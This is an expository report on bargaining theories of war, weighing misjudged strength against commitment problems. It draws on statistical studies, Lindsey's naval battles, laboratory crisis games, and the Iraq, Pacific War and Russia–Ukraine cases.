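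Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States feared, without conclusive evidence, that Iraq was developing weapons that would make it much harder to confront later. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The most important mistake was therefore about Iraq's future strength rather than about who would win a war in 2003.

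Iraq had trouble proving that it was not arming, partly because its leader, Saddam Hussein, did not want Iran to see how weak his country was. Debs adds that American promises not to attack a cooperative Iraq were not credible. If Saddam expected an invasion whatever he did, he had little reason to cooperate fully with inspectors.

The theory explains why Washington might have attacked without proof, but it fits the final months before the war less well. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, and in early March 2003 they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A government that weighed this news properly should have become less worried. *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, by David Lake, traces the main failures of information to biased decision-making, not to deliberate deception by the enemy. If he is right, a hidden shift in power explains why Washington was suspicious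 better than why it stayed suspicious after the inspections.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts different evidence.

| Evidence | Misjudged strength | Visible shift in power | Hidden shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' private reasons for fighting | The enemy overrates its chances | The enemy will be stronger later | The enemy may be arming secretly |
| Who attacks | Either side | The side that expects to weaken | The side that fears a secret programme |
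| What could have prevented the war | Convincing proof of current strength | A guarantee that the terms would last | Reliable inspections |
| When the war can end | Once the two estimates are close enough | Once the shift is over or no longer possible | Once the attacker can rule out a programme |

Records of why a government rejected an offer would be especially useful. If its leaders thought the offer was too small given their chances of winning, and their estimate conflicted with the enemy's, this supports misjudged strength as the cause. If they thought the terms were good but would not last, this supports a commitment problem. Private discussions are better evidence than speeches, because governments have reasons to misstate their confidence and fears in public.

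The way a war ends can also help distinguish misjudged strength from a commitment problem. A settlement soon after surprising battles would fit the principle of convergence in Slantchev (2003) and point to misjudged strength, especially if neither side's prospects of growth had changed. A commitment problem would be more likely if a government had accepted the enemy's estimate of the odds but kept fighting until it had disarmed the enemy.

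A single war will rarely show whether shifting power matters more than misjudged power. Powell warns that when both sides have private information, bargaining models can produce almost any behaviour in some equilibrium, so theory alone can't rule out an explanation based on that information. He suggests judging which mechanism more convincingly explains a whole set of cases.

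## What statistics and experiments show about misjudged strength

It is hard to test whether misjudged strength causes war because researchers rarely know what both governments believed beforehand, and they need to know this for crises that ended peacefully as well as for wars. They can't infer from the outbreak of war that both sides were optimistic, because then no war could count against the theory. Public statements are a poor guide, since governments have reasons to misrepresent their strength. Archives don't always settle the question. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, points out that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. Records are usually even thinner for crises that didn't end in war.

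Gartzke's title, *War Is in the Error Term*, refers to a further difficulty. The two governments could usually see anything a researcher can measure, and they would have allowed for it when they bargained. If they still fought over their relative strength, the cause was probably something outsiders could not see. In a statistical model, that cause is part of the error term, which is the part of the outcome that the measured factors don't explain.

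Commitment problems make the test even harder, because they can cause wars without any optimism. Lindsey adds that models with both optimism and commitment problems make different predictions from models with only one. He concludes that researchers can't use data on wars between states to test the two explanations separately.

### Secret alliances

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to study a kind of strength that rivals could not see at the time but researchers can see now. States formed 36 secret offensive or defensive alliances between 1815 and 1956, over 20% of all offensive and defensive alliances in the period. Researchers can tell from these treaties that a state had hidden support before a dispute began, without having to infer it from the dispute itself.

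According to a summary in *Chicago Policy Review*, Bas and Schub measured optimism by estimating how each state in a pair would have judged its own chance of winning. They took each state's strength from the Composite Index of National Capabilities, a standard score based on population, industry and military resources. In their estimates, a state knows its own strength and that of its public and secret allies. It also knows the strength of its rival and the rival's public allies, but has to guess how much secret support they have.

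Suppose, as a simplification, that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. A has a strength of 4, B has 6, and A has a secret ally with 5. A puts its chance at 9/15, or 60%. If B doesn't suspect the ally exists, it puts its own chance at 6/10, also 60%. The estimates add up to 120%, which would rule out a settlement only if the total cost of war were less than a fifth of the prize. If B allowed for hidden support worth 1, its estimate would fall to 6/11, or about 55%, and the sum to about 115%.

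Bas and Schub found that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a new militarised dispute from 2.7% to 4.3%. The likelihood also rose with the size of the disagreement, from 2.6% to 3.1% when the sum of the two sides' estimates rose from 0.8 to 1.3. (The sum can be below 1 if the two sides suspect more hidden support than there is.) Both results allow for the two states' relative power, the distance between them, their types of government and any existing alliances between them. A militarised dispute can be only a threat or a show of force, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of war.

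The measure allows for each side's guess about its rival's secret allies, but Bas and Schub had to estimate that guess and may have estimated it wrongly. Some governments probably learned of their rivals' treaties from spies, in which case the real disagreement was smaller than the measured one. The data also leave out secret clauses in public treaties and any secret alliances that historians have never discovered. According to the summary, these gaps may make the estimated effect too small.

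Lindsey's main objection is that states with secret allies may differ from other states in ways that also make conflict more likely. A government that already plans to attack has a reason to recruit allies and keep them secret. In that case, the dispute would have happened even if the government's rival had known the true balance of strength. Controlling for distance or type of government doesn't remove this problem, because neither measures a government's intentions.

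The objection is serious, although hiding an ally and planning to fight can be parts of the same decision. A state that only wanted to deter an attack would normally publicise its alliance. A state that keeps it secret gives up some deterrence but may gain an advantage in war, a trade-off Slantchev described in *Feigning Weakness*. Data on who started each dispute could help separate the two explanations. If secret allies matter because the state that has them already planned to attack, that state should usually start the dispute, but if they matter because the rival overrates its own chances, the rival should often start it by making demands it would otherwise have avoided.

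Brian Lai's 2004 study of secret mobilisation has a similar weakness. Lai found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised secretly, but a state that had already decided to fight would have reasons to do so. Lindsey adds that neither study can separate rational from irrational optimism. A government with a secret ally may judge its chances correctly while its rival underestimates them, or the government may overestimate what the ally will contribute.

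### The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia and Herzegovina in October 1908. Serbia objected and hoped for Russian support. On their account, Serbia did not know about Germany's secret commitment to Austria-Hungary, so Serbia and Austria-Hungary had different expectations about whether Germany would become involved. This made the crisis worse. The crisis ended without a war in March 1909, after Germany pressed Russia to accept the annexation and Serbia gave way.

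The ending fits the theory fairly well, because Serbia backed down once it was clear that Germany would support Austria-Hungary and Russia would not fight. But the case as a whole fits less well than the statistical measure suggests. Although Germany and Austria-Hungary had published their main alliance treaty in 1888, Serbia could not know how far Germany would go if Austria-Hungary attacked first. That depended on German resolve as well as on the strength of the two armies. Serbia also had to guess what Russia would do, which was unrelated to Austria-Hungary's secrets.

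### Equal power as a sign of uncertainty

Other researchers have used indirect evidence. William Reed (2003) treated equal power as a sign of uncertainty, because a war between two equally strong states is hard to predict. He found that war was more common when uncertainty, measured this way, was higher. Slantchev (2004) used the same measure and found that uncertainty made wars longer. According to *Chicago Policy Review*, researchers broadly agreed until recently that evenly matched states were more likely to fight.

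Using equal power in this way makes some sense, because the same uncertainty about one side's strength leaves more room for disagreement when the two sides look equal. Suppose again that a side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and that B appears to have a strength of 10 but could have anything from 5 to 15. If A has a strength of 10, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from 40% to 67%. If A has a strength of 100, the range is only 87% to 95%.

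Equal strength is still a weak measure of disagreement, because rivals can be unsure who will win and yet agree on the odds, which leaves them room to settle. Two people who bet on a coin toss can't predict the result, but they agree that each has a 50% chance. Disagreement can also be large when one side looks far stronger, as Russia did against Japan in 1904. And two states often become equal when one is overtaking the other, so a link between equality and war could come from a commitment problem instead.

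In 2014 Bas and Schub measured uncertainty about the balance of military power in the world as a whole, instead of within each pair of states. They found that more uncertainty went with less conflict. This doesn't necessarily contradict their later results on secret alliances. If both governments know that the outcome of a war is hard to predict, caution may make them more willing to settle. A secret alliance, however, makes one government misjudge its chances without making it less confident.

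### How poorly standard measures predict the winner

Many of these studies rely on measures of national strength that may be poor predictors of who would win. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, and found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. If so, two states with equal scores may not have had equal chances of winning, and the probabilities that Bas and Schub calculated from similar scores may be far from the governments' own estimates.

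This failure may occur because the ratio combines the available information badly, or because the information that matters is hidden. The theory of misjudged strength implies that hidden information should account for some of the failure. When a state looks much weaker than its rival, it will usually give way unless it has an advantage that others can't see. The disputes that do take place are therefore an unusual sample, in which the visible balance is a poor guide to the real one.

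Carroll and Kenkel's solution suggests that the first reason is at least part of the answer. They used machine learning to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, a short summary of their article, explains that the new score uses the same data sources as the old ratio. No formula could have extracted hidden information from those data, so the old ratio must have failed to use some of the visible information.

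The new score also changed the results on when conflict is likely. According to the summary, the risk was highest when the state with fewer benefits had much more power than its rival, which counts against the view that equal power is especially dangerous. The finding fits the bargaining model, in which a strong state can gain more by threatening war when it has a small share of the prize than when it already has most of it. But it doesn't show why the two sides would fail to agree on new terms. The cause could be secrets, a commitment problem or something else.

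### Battles between sailing fleets

To test the theory without measuring beliefs, Lindsey chose naval battles in the age of sail, because an admiral who didn't want to fight could usually try to sail away. He calls a battle mutual if both sides chose to fight. In other battles, one fleet was caught while fleeing or could not reasonably leave, for example because it was trapped or protecting a convoy.

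Each admiral could see roughly how many guns the other had, but knew more about the condition of his own ships and crews. Lindsey's main prediction is that visible strength should help predict the result when one side had no choice but to fight, but not when both chose to. A fleet that looks weaker will stay and fight only if its admiral knows of advantages that the enemy can't see, and on average these should make up for its visible disadvantage.

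Suppose, in his model, that each fleet has an even chance of winning a chase. If the enemy wants to fight, an admiral who also chooses to fight raises the chance of a battle from 50% to 100%. If the enemy wants to flee, he raises it from zero to 50%. His choice makes the same difference either way, so he should compare his own true strength with the enemy's expected strength. Optimism can therefore lead to fighting even between rational admirals, unlike in the dice game, where Alice's choice matters only if Bob agrees to play.

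Suppose one fleet appears to have a strength of 20 and the other 10, and ignore the costs of battle and retreat. The first fleet fights if its true strength is above 10, and the second fights if its true strength is above 20. In the distribution Lindsey assumes, a fleet whose strength is above some level exceeds that level, on average, by its original expected strength. When both fleets choose to fight, the first therefore has an average strength of 10 + 20 = 30 and the second has 20 + 10 = 30, so they are evenly matched on average even though one looked twice as strong.

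The exact result depends on this distribution, in which a fleet is sometimes far stronger than it looks. If true strength were instead equally likely to be anything within 50% of visible strength, a fleet that looked half as strong as its enemy would never choose to fight. If two fleets had visible strengths of 12 and 10, those that chose to fight would have average true strengths of 14 and 13.5, so the gap would shrink from 2 to 0.5 but not disappear. It is therefore safer to predict only that visible strength should matter much less in mutual battles.

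Lindsey tested this with 92 battles that the British navy fought between 1650 and 1833, all with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them, both sides chose to fight. He measured visible strength mainly by number of guns, and success by the share of the enemy's ships that a fleet captured or sank.

Visible strength mattered much more in the other 58 battles. For every extra 10 percentage points in its share of the guns present, a fleet captured or sank about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships, compared with about 1 percentage point more in mutual battles. This difference helps rule out the explanation that guns are a bad measure of strength, since a bad measure should have failed in both kinds of battle.

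The side that could have avoided the battle, or did the chasing, also tended to win. On balance it captured or sank about 45% of the enemy's ships. This suggests admirals judged their chances fairly well, and Lindsey takes it as evidence against widespread delusion.

The results for mutual battles are imprecise because they rest on only 34 cases. Lindsey's standard errors imply that the true figure could be as high as about 9 percentage points, still well below 15. In two other tests, which did not measure losses relative to fleet size, the difference between the two kinds of battle was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The abstract of Lindsey's later article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), reports only that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" in mutual battles, which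 seems the right conclusion.

The test also requires that admirals could avoid battle without losing much, and Lindsey has good evidence that they often could. Under English instructions from 1650, commanders were not to engage a larger fleet unless they had some other advantage. In 1690 the Earl of Torrington, who had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, wanted to retreat and fought at Beachy Head only because the Queen ordered him to. He lost badly, but a court martial acquitted him.

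But caution was not always safe. Lindsey mentions Admiral John Byng, whom the navy shot in 1757 after the Battle of Minorca, as an example of what could happen to an admiral who lost. The court martial had convicted Byng of failing to do his utmost against the enemy, which must have made other admirals more reluctant to avoid a fight.

The battles are harder to apply to war between states, because a fleet that sailed away usually gave up only a stretch of open sea, while a state that backs down may lose territory or influence. The admirals also had nothing to divide and made each other no offers. The study supports the claim that two well-informed commanders can both choose a damaging fight because each has favourable secret information, but it doesn't show that this is why negotiations fail.

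### Laboratory crises

Experimenters, unlike historians, can control what each side knows. By 1991, economists were studying strikes this way, using games in which one bargainer had private information. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) used a game modeling an international crisis in which both sides have private information. They ran 12 sessions with 96 undergraduates, who played for money and changed partners after each round.

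In each round, player 1 decided whether to challenge player 2. Without a challenge, both got nothing. If challenged, player 2 could give way or resist. If player 2 gave way, player 1 gained 0.5 and player 2 lost 0.3. If player 2 resisted, player 1 had to back down or fight. If player 1 backed down, player 2 gained 0.5 and player 1 lost 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others. If they fought, each player received 0.5 plus a private value that could be positive or negative and averaged zero. Each knew only their own private value.

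After seeing what the other player did, the subjects guessed that player's private value and earned more if their guess was close. The table compares their average guesses with the true averages.

| What the other player did | True average (backing down costs 0.3) | Average guess | True average (backing down costs 0.1) | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
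| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Gave way | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

The subjects partly understood costly signals. Player 2 guessed higher in sessions where backing down was expensive, which made a challenge stronger evidence of a high private value. But in every row except the first, the guesses were too close to zero, the average value before anyone had acted. When player 2 resisted, player 1 raised the estimate of player 2's value by only about three-quarters as much as was justified.

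This matters for Fey and Ramsay's theorem, which relies on each side losing confidence when it sees that its rival is willing to fight. Tingley and Wang's subjects drew the right conclusion but didn't take it far enough, so some unjustified optimism could survive a rival's resistance. (They were better at interpreting a challenge, so this wasn't a general failure to learn from what others did.)

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often hidden information causes fighting, because the subjects had private values in every round, leaving no rounds with public values for comparison. The payoffs allow a rough estimate of the difference. Rational players following the equilibrium strategies would fight in about 46% of rounds when backing down cost 0.3 and about 50% when it cost 0.1. If both players' values were public, they would fight in about 43% of rounds in either case. Hidden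 information should therefore add only three to seven percentage points.

The effect is small because fighting in this game is usually worthwhile. Each player gets 0.5 on average from fighting, and nothing if player 1 doesn't challenge. In the bargaining theory of war, by contrast, fighting wastes something the two sides could have divided. The private values also resemble resolve more than strength, since each affects only its owner's payoff from fighting. A player who learned that the other had a high value would expect more resistance, but not a worse result from fighting.

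Quek's experiment did compare public with private information, but only under shifting power. So the two studies don't show how much hidden strength would raise the rate of fighting when power is stable and war is costly. An experiment could test this by having pairs of players divide a sum of money, making fighting expensive, and hiding their odds of winning from one or both players in some rounds.

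Later experiments have made the players more like governments. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had groups play a crisis game and varied the payoffs, group size and voting rules. The results differed from the standard equilibrium, which is another reason not to assume that real governments behave exactly as the models predict.

Lindsey has broader doubts about laboratory evidence. Students playing for a few dollars face very different pressures from leaders whose decisions may kill thousands of people. Experimenters also tell their subjects what the possible types are and how likely each one is, whereas governments have to work this out themselves. In addition, theorists have shown that small changes in the rules of a crisis game can greatly change what rational players should do. These are good reasons to distrust any particular rate of conflict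 from a laboratory. They matter less for the finding that people learn too little from resistance, because Tingley and Wang gave their subjects better information about the possible types than most governments have, and the subjects still made this mistake.

### How the results fit together

The naval battles and the laboratory games test different steps in the argument. Lindsey's admirals seem to have done well at weighing what they knew about their own fleet against what they could see of the enemy. Tingley and Wang's subjects only partly worked out what a rival's behaviour revealed. If governments behave the same way, each could use its own secrets sensibly but give too little weight to signs that its rival has secrets too. Their estimates could then stay too far apart for a settlement even after both had shown that they were ready to fight.

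The claim that misjudged strength makes governments reject terms they would otherwise accept still depends mostly on theory and on the histories of particular crises. Bas and Schub's study of secret alliances comes closest to showing this between states, but they had no record of what either side offered or refused before a dispute. The naval battles involved no offers, and Tingley and Wang fixed the terms in advance.

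## Whether great superiority removes the risk of misjudgement

Misjudged strength seems most dangerous when rivals are closely matched. If one side is far stronger, no plausible error would change which side each expects to win, so the two should have little to disagree about.

The bargaining model supports this. In the previous section's example, state A is about ten times as strong as its rival, B, and A's chance of winning is between 87% and 95%, depending on what B is hiding about its strength. If both sides know this range, A will not put its own chance above 95%, and B will not put its own above 13%. Their estimates add up to at most 108%, so some settlement is acceptable to both as long as war would cost them more than 8% of the prize in total.

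But this argument covers only errors about who would win. A superior side can correctly predict that it would win and still misjudge the losses it would suffer or who else would join the war.

### Winning and winning cheaply

In the earlier example, both players know the odds of winning $100 and war costs A $20, but B's cost could be anything from $0 to $40. The table shows what happens as A gets stronger.

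| A's chance of winning | A's best demand | Chance that B fights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60 | 25% |
| 70% | $80 | 25% |
| 90% | $100 | 25% |
| 95% | $100 | 12.5% |
| 99% | $100 | 2.5% |

As A grows stronger, it demands more, so the risk of war stays the same until A demands the whole prize. After that, further superiority makes war less likely, because A cannot demand more and B has less and less reason to resist.

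The table also assumes that A knows its own costs. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning and expects a war to cost it only $4. It then does best to demand $98 and accept a 45% risk of war. If it knew the true cost was $40, it would demand $80, which B would always accept. A's estimate of who would win is correct in both cases, but underestimating the cost makes it take a large risk instead of none.

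Third parties can make the two sides disagree again about who would win, as in the earlier example of a secret ally. If A has a strength of 100 and B has 10, A puts its chance of winning at 91%, its share of the total strength. If B expects help from a friend with a strength of 40, it puts its own chance at 50/150, or 33%. The two estimates add up to 124%, although A is ten times as strong as B.

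### Goliath's curse

A compellent threat is a demand that a state do something, such as hand over territory, backed by a threat of force. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, tried to explain why such threats often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents. He argues that a weak state worries about its reputation, because if it gives in once, it may face further demands.

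According to *Goliath's Curse*, a challenger can overcome this by asking for less or offering something in return, but it has to recognise how much its target would lose by giving in. Sechser argues that military strength makes that loss harder to judge.

Suppose B has a 30% chance of winning $100 and war costs each side $10, so war is worth $20 to B and $60 to A. If B gives in, it will look weak and lose a further $15 in the next dispute, if there is one. B thinks another dispute is 80% likely, so it needs $20 + 0.8 × $15 = $32 to settle. A could pay this and keep $68. But A thinks another dispute is only 20% likely and assumes B agrees, so it offers $23, and B fights.

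Sechser's model assumes that the weaker state thinks another dispute is more likely than the stronger state does, and that this gap in beliefs grows with the imbalance of power. Debs objects to this assumption, seeing no clear reason for it. Standard models of reputation suggest the opposite, because a strong state has commitments in many places and so should worry more about its reputation. American leaders in the Cold War, for example, feared that if one country fell to communism, others would follow.

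The objection seems right as a criticism of the model, but a weak state can resist without forecasting differently from its opponent. In the example, A could also make its mistake if it agreed that another dispute was likely but underestimated how much B would lose in it.

The data on compellent threats are also hard to interpret. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, states in one dataset were more likely to make successful threats when they had less conventional power than their opponents. The post treats this as a sign of a problem with the data, since it implies that weakness is an asset. Another possibility is that strong states often get what they want without an explicit threat, so the threats in the data come mostly from harder cases.

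### Whether promises of restraint matter

A strong state's threats are easy to believe, but its target may doubt that compliance will bring restraint. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that greater power makes this doubt harder to overcome, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this argument with a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. Libya shows why a target might hesitate to comply. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme after the invasion of Iraq, but in 2011 rebels with NATO's support overthrew and killed him.

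Debs accepts that such promises are often not credible but doubts that this causes wars when the two sides can bargain over terms. Suppose B would accept $20 this year and $20 next year if A could commit to both payments. If A can't commit, and B knows that accepting will reveal its weakness and reduce next year's payment to $12, B can ask for $28 now. A still pays $40 in total, so it has no more reason to risk war than if it could commit.

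This works only if A can give enough at the start. It would not have helped Gaddafi if he feared losing his life, and it fails in Powell's model when power shifts by more than a side can immediately compensate for.

### Two paths to victory

Debs's own explanation is that a strong state may hope to crush its rival and never have to make concessions again. In his model, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A decisive battle gives the winner both prizes. After a stalemate, neither side gets the first prize, and they bargain over the second.

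Suppose A does not know whether B is fragile or sturdy, and each side loses 0.05 from each battle. The table gives the results of a battle.

| B's type | A wins | B wins | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Sturdy | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If there were only one prize, a fragile B would accept 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, and a sturdy B would insist on 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A harsh offer of 0.04 would save A 0.11 if B were fragile but lose A 0.6 if B were sturdy, so A would make one only if it thought the probability that B was sturdy was below about 15%.

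With two prizes of equal importance to both sides, the harsh offer saves A 0.28 if B is fragile, and the threshold rises to about 32%. Most of the increase occurs because a settlement now covers two prizes, while A bears the losses of a battle only once. The rest occurs because a fragile B fears collapse. A side that survives the first battle gets 0.15 in the second period. A fragile B has only a 10% chance of a stalemate, compared with 50% for a sturdy B, so it will settle for less. If A were uncertain only about B's resolve, the second period would not change the threshold.

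Debs concludes that great superiority can cause war because the stronger side hopes for a knockout. His result compares strong and weak challengers while holding some other quantities fixed, including how much better a sturdy B would do in battle than a fragile one. In reality, this difference would probably shrink if A became overwhelmingly strong, as the argument at the start of this section suggests. The danger seems greatest when A has a good chance of a quick victory but B might survive the first blow.

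Debs then assumes that neither country knows the other's capabilities or resolve. A makes a harsh offer, and B refuses it if B is sturdy, or fragile but resolved. After a stalemate, A makes a generous offer to end the war if it has little resolve, and keeps pressing if it is resolved.

Suppose B refuses and is in fact sturdy. A can't tell why B refused, and puts a 70% probability on B being fragile but resolved. A therefore estimates its chance of a quick victory at 0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 66%. B thinks there is a 70% chance that A will tire after a stalemate, so it estimates its chance of either winning the battle or getting good terms afterwards at 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 55%. The two estimates add up to 121%, even though at most one of these outcomes can happen.

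B can be this hopeful even if it knows that A is more likely to win a decisive battle, because B only needs to survive until A decides that winning isn't worth it.

### The Pacific War

In 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and the United States had about four times Japan's military capabilities. Some scholars blame Japan's decision to attack on irrational optimism. Others say Japan's leaders knew the odds were poor but feared a long decline under American economic influence, and so attribute the war to a commitment problem. Debs thinks the second account leaves out how each side expected to succeed.

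Throughout the war, Japanese officials aimed to make the United States accept less than total victory; they did not expect to conquer it. Before a conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941, they wrote that an American surrender was close to impossible, but that the war might end if early Japanese successes or the surrender of Britain changed American public opinion. After losing at Midway and Guadalcanal, Japan planned instead to inflict one great defeat on the advancing Americans, and by 1945 it planned to inflict unacceptable losses on an invasion of the home islands.

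Japan's leaders kept looking for signs that their plan was working. When the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in July 1945, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki took it as evidence that they wanted to stop fighting, and told business leaders that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". After the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, he began to fear that the United States would keep dropping bombs instead of invading, which would have removed the battle Japan's plan depended on. The army minister still wanted to fight for better terms, and the cabinet was evenly divided until the emperor intervened.

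The case supports Debs's account of the weaker side well. His evidence about the stronger side is thinner. Roosevelt's statements about destroying Japanese military power date from 1943 and 1944, after the war had begun, so they don't show that hope of an easy victory made the United States bargain harder in 1941. Japan's behaviour in the last months of the war is also hard to explain as rational learning. Its ambassador in Moscow told the foreign minister that the minister's proposals had no connection with reality, and the minister rejected the advice.

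### Who would win in Ukraine

Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on the standard index when it invaded in February 2022, and most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. Instead, the attack on Kyiv failed, and Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine within about a month.

*Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (İdrisoğlu and Spaniel, 2024) finds strong evidence that private information contributed to the war. Chronic problems between Russia's government and its armed forces left the army unprepared and the Kremlin unaware of it. Ukraine had reports of these problems and also knew more about its own resolve. As a result, Russia demanded more than Ukraine would concede.

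Ukraine knew something important about Russia's army that Russian leaders did not, whereas in the usual model, each side knows its own strength best. Telling Russian leaders would probably have achieved little, since Ukraine would have wanted them to doubt their army whether or not it was ready.

Russian sources later acknowledged similar failures. Minic (2023) reports that Russian military theorists wrote about a profound lack of preparation. In November 2025, Vladimir Chirkin, a former commander of Russia's ground forces, told a Russian outlet that the country had shown its usual tendency to underestimate the enemy and overestimate itself, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media (*Russian Former Commander Slams Invasion Strategy, Calls It Underprepared*). Hindsight may influence these judgements, but both come from people who know the Russian military.

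Re: Russia's *The Trap of Advantage*, an analysis from July 2026, disputes the common view that generals and intelligence officers simply misinformed President Putin. It argues that the invasion plan relied less on the army's real strength than on Ukrainians believing in that strength and not resisting. Russia had no alternative plan in case they fought, and the invading forces had no unified command. The prediction of a quick and easy war was mainly an argument for starting one, and Putin's circle treated doubts about it as cowardice.

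The two accounts differ on what could have prevented the invasion. An honest report on its army might have led the Kremlin to moderate its demands if it lacked information, but it would probably have ignored the report if it had already decided to invade and was looking for arguments to justify it. Outside analysts also expected Russia to win quickly, which suggests that the error did not come only from flattery in Moscow.

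Part of the outsiders' mistake may have been to judge Russia by its national resources rather than by the force it sent. *Russia's Military Failures in Ukraine*, from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, notes that small attacking forces have sometimes won, as when 100,000 American-led troops defeated an Iraqi army of 400,000 in 2003. But the Americans had a complete technological advantage and knew almost everything happening on the battlefield.

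### What the war would cost

After the first attack failed, Russia could still expect to win a longer war. Re: Russia puts Russia's initial advantage over Ukraine at 3.5 to 1 in population, 9 to 1 in economic output and 8 to 1 in government spending. Yet in four years Russia took only about 9,000 of the 13,000 to 14,000 square kilometres of Donetsk and Luhansk that Ukraine still held when this second campaign began. Re: Russia estimates that the contract army alone cost about 2.5% of Russia's economic output in 2025.

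Superiority may have contributed to this error. Russia could replace heavy losses, so it kept using a method of attack that caused them, even as drones and minefields made breakthroughs harder. Ukraine was short of soldiers and shells, so it had to find ways to fight that used fewer of both. By the time Russia had assembled a force four times the size of the original one, large ground offensives had become much less effective.

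This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from others. Re: Russia also says that the Kremlin limited mobilisation to keep public and elite support, and that it hoped Ukraine or its Western backers would run out of soldiers, money or patience. A government with those aims might accept slow, expensive advances without misjudging their cost.

Ukraine also misjudged the losses Russia would bear. In 2023 General Valery Zaluzhny, then commander of Ukraine's forces, admitted he had been wrong to think heavy casualties would stop Russia. He estimated that at least 150,000 Russians had died. Debs presents the war as another case of two competing paths to victory. By late 2023 neither had worked, because Ukraine had survived the first blow and Russia had not tired of fighting. According to CSDS (2023), a policy brief from a research centre in Brussels, the leaders of both countries still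 believed their side could win.

### Who else would join

Western countries did not send armies to Ukraine, but their money and weapons changed the war. Re: Russia estimates this support at just over $100 billion a year, or about 5% of Russia's economic output, and argues that Ukraine could not have held out without it.

In *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors*, Polianskii concludes from Russian leaders' public statements that they expected the West to stand down because they thought Russia had the upper hand. Just before the invasion of Ukraine, former president Dmitry Medvedev predicted that Western governments would soon ask to restore relations, as they had after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Public statements can be propaganda, but Russia also left about $300 billion of its reserves in Western countries, which then froze the money. If Russia had expected such a strong response,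 it would have had good reason to move the money first.

In *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*, Rosa and Benati (2025) also think that Russia underestimated the chance of Western support. They model the crisis as a game among Russia, Ukraine and the West. By 2022 Ukraine would resist whatever the others did, so the outcome depended on Russia and the West. The table shows how Rosa and Benati rank the results for each, with 8 as the best.

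| | West supports Ukraine | West stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades | Russia 1, West 2 | Russia 8, West 1 |
| Russia holds back | Russia 2, West 4 | Russia 3, West 6 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. Russia wants to invade if the West will stay out, but the West would rather help Ukraine than watch it fall. If Russia expects that help, it prefers to hold back, and the West then has no need to promise any. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random: Russia invades two-thirds of the time and the West supports Ukraine five-sixths of the time. Rosa and Benati warn against taking these numbers literally, since the rankings don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

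The model shows why Western support was hard to predict, but it doesn't show that Russia misjudged its likelihood. In the equilibrium, Russia knows how likely support is and sometimes invades anyway, so a war with Western support is a lost gamble rather than an error. Polianskii's evidence is more useful on this point because it concerns what Russian leaders expected.

In a version of their model with secret costs, Rosa and Benati find that more Russian uncertainty about the cost to the West of abandoning Ukraine could reduce the chance of invasion from 50% to 15%. But they assume that this cost lies somewhere between zero and a maximum, and they increase uncertainty by raising the maximum, which also raises the average. Their equations imply that more uncertainty would barely change the chance of invasion if the average stayed the same. Deterrence in this model depends mainly on Russia believing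 that abandoning Ukraine would be very costly for the West.

### Aims that left no room for a deal

The competing explanation is that no acceptable settlement existed in 2022, even if both sides had estimated their relative strength accurately. Smith (2024) argues that commitment problems help explain both Russian and Ukrainian decisions before the invasion. Russia may have feared that Ukraine would become stronger through closer ties with the West. Ukraine had reason to fear that concessions would invite further demands. Small Wars Journal also identifies this fear as an obstacle to a later peace.

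Rosa and Benati emphasise what Russia wanted. In 2014 it took Crimea, and Ukraine gave way because it could survive without the territory. In 2022 Russia sent its main force towards Kyiv to replace the government, so giving way would have ended Ukraine's independence. Rosa and Benati treat this as an indivisible issue. They even argue that Russia preferred a war against an unsupported Ukraine to a Ukrainian surrender, because it wanted to intimidate other former Soviet states.

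That ranking is uncertain because they infer it largely from Russia's deployments and Putin's speech on the day of the invasion. Control over a country's government can also be divided in principle, since Russia and Ukraine could have agreed on neutrality or limits on Ukraine's army. But a Ukraine weak enough to satisfy Russia could not have stopped it from demanding the rest, so the problem is one of commitment, as with the indivisible prizes earlier in the report.

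Superiority can also lead a state to make severe demands. *Coercion, Survival, and War* starts from the premise that a strong state should threaten a weak one only when it expects the weak state to give in. Such threats still often fail, sometimes because conceding would endanger the target's survival. A state that expects to win easily has little reason to limit its demands, so Russia's confidence may help explain why it made demands that Ukraine could not accept.

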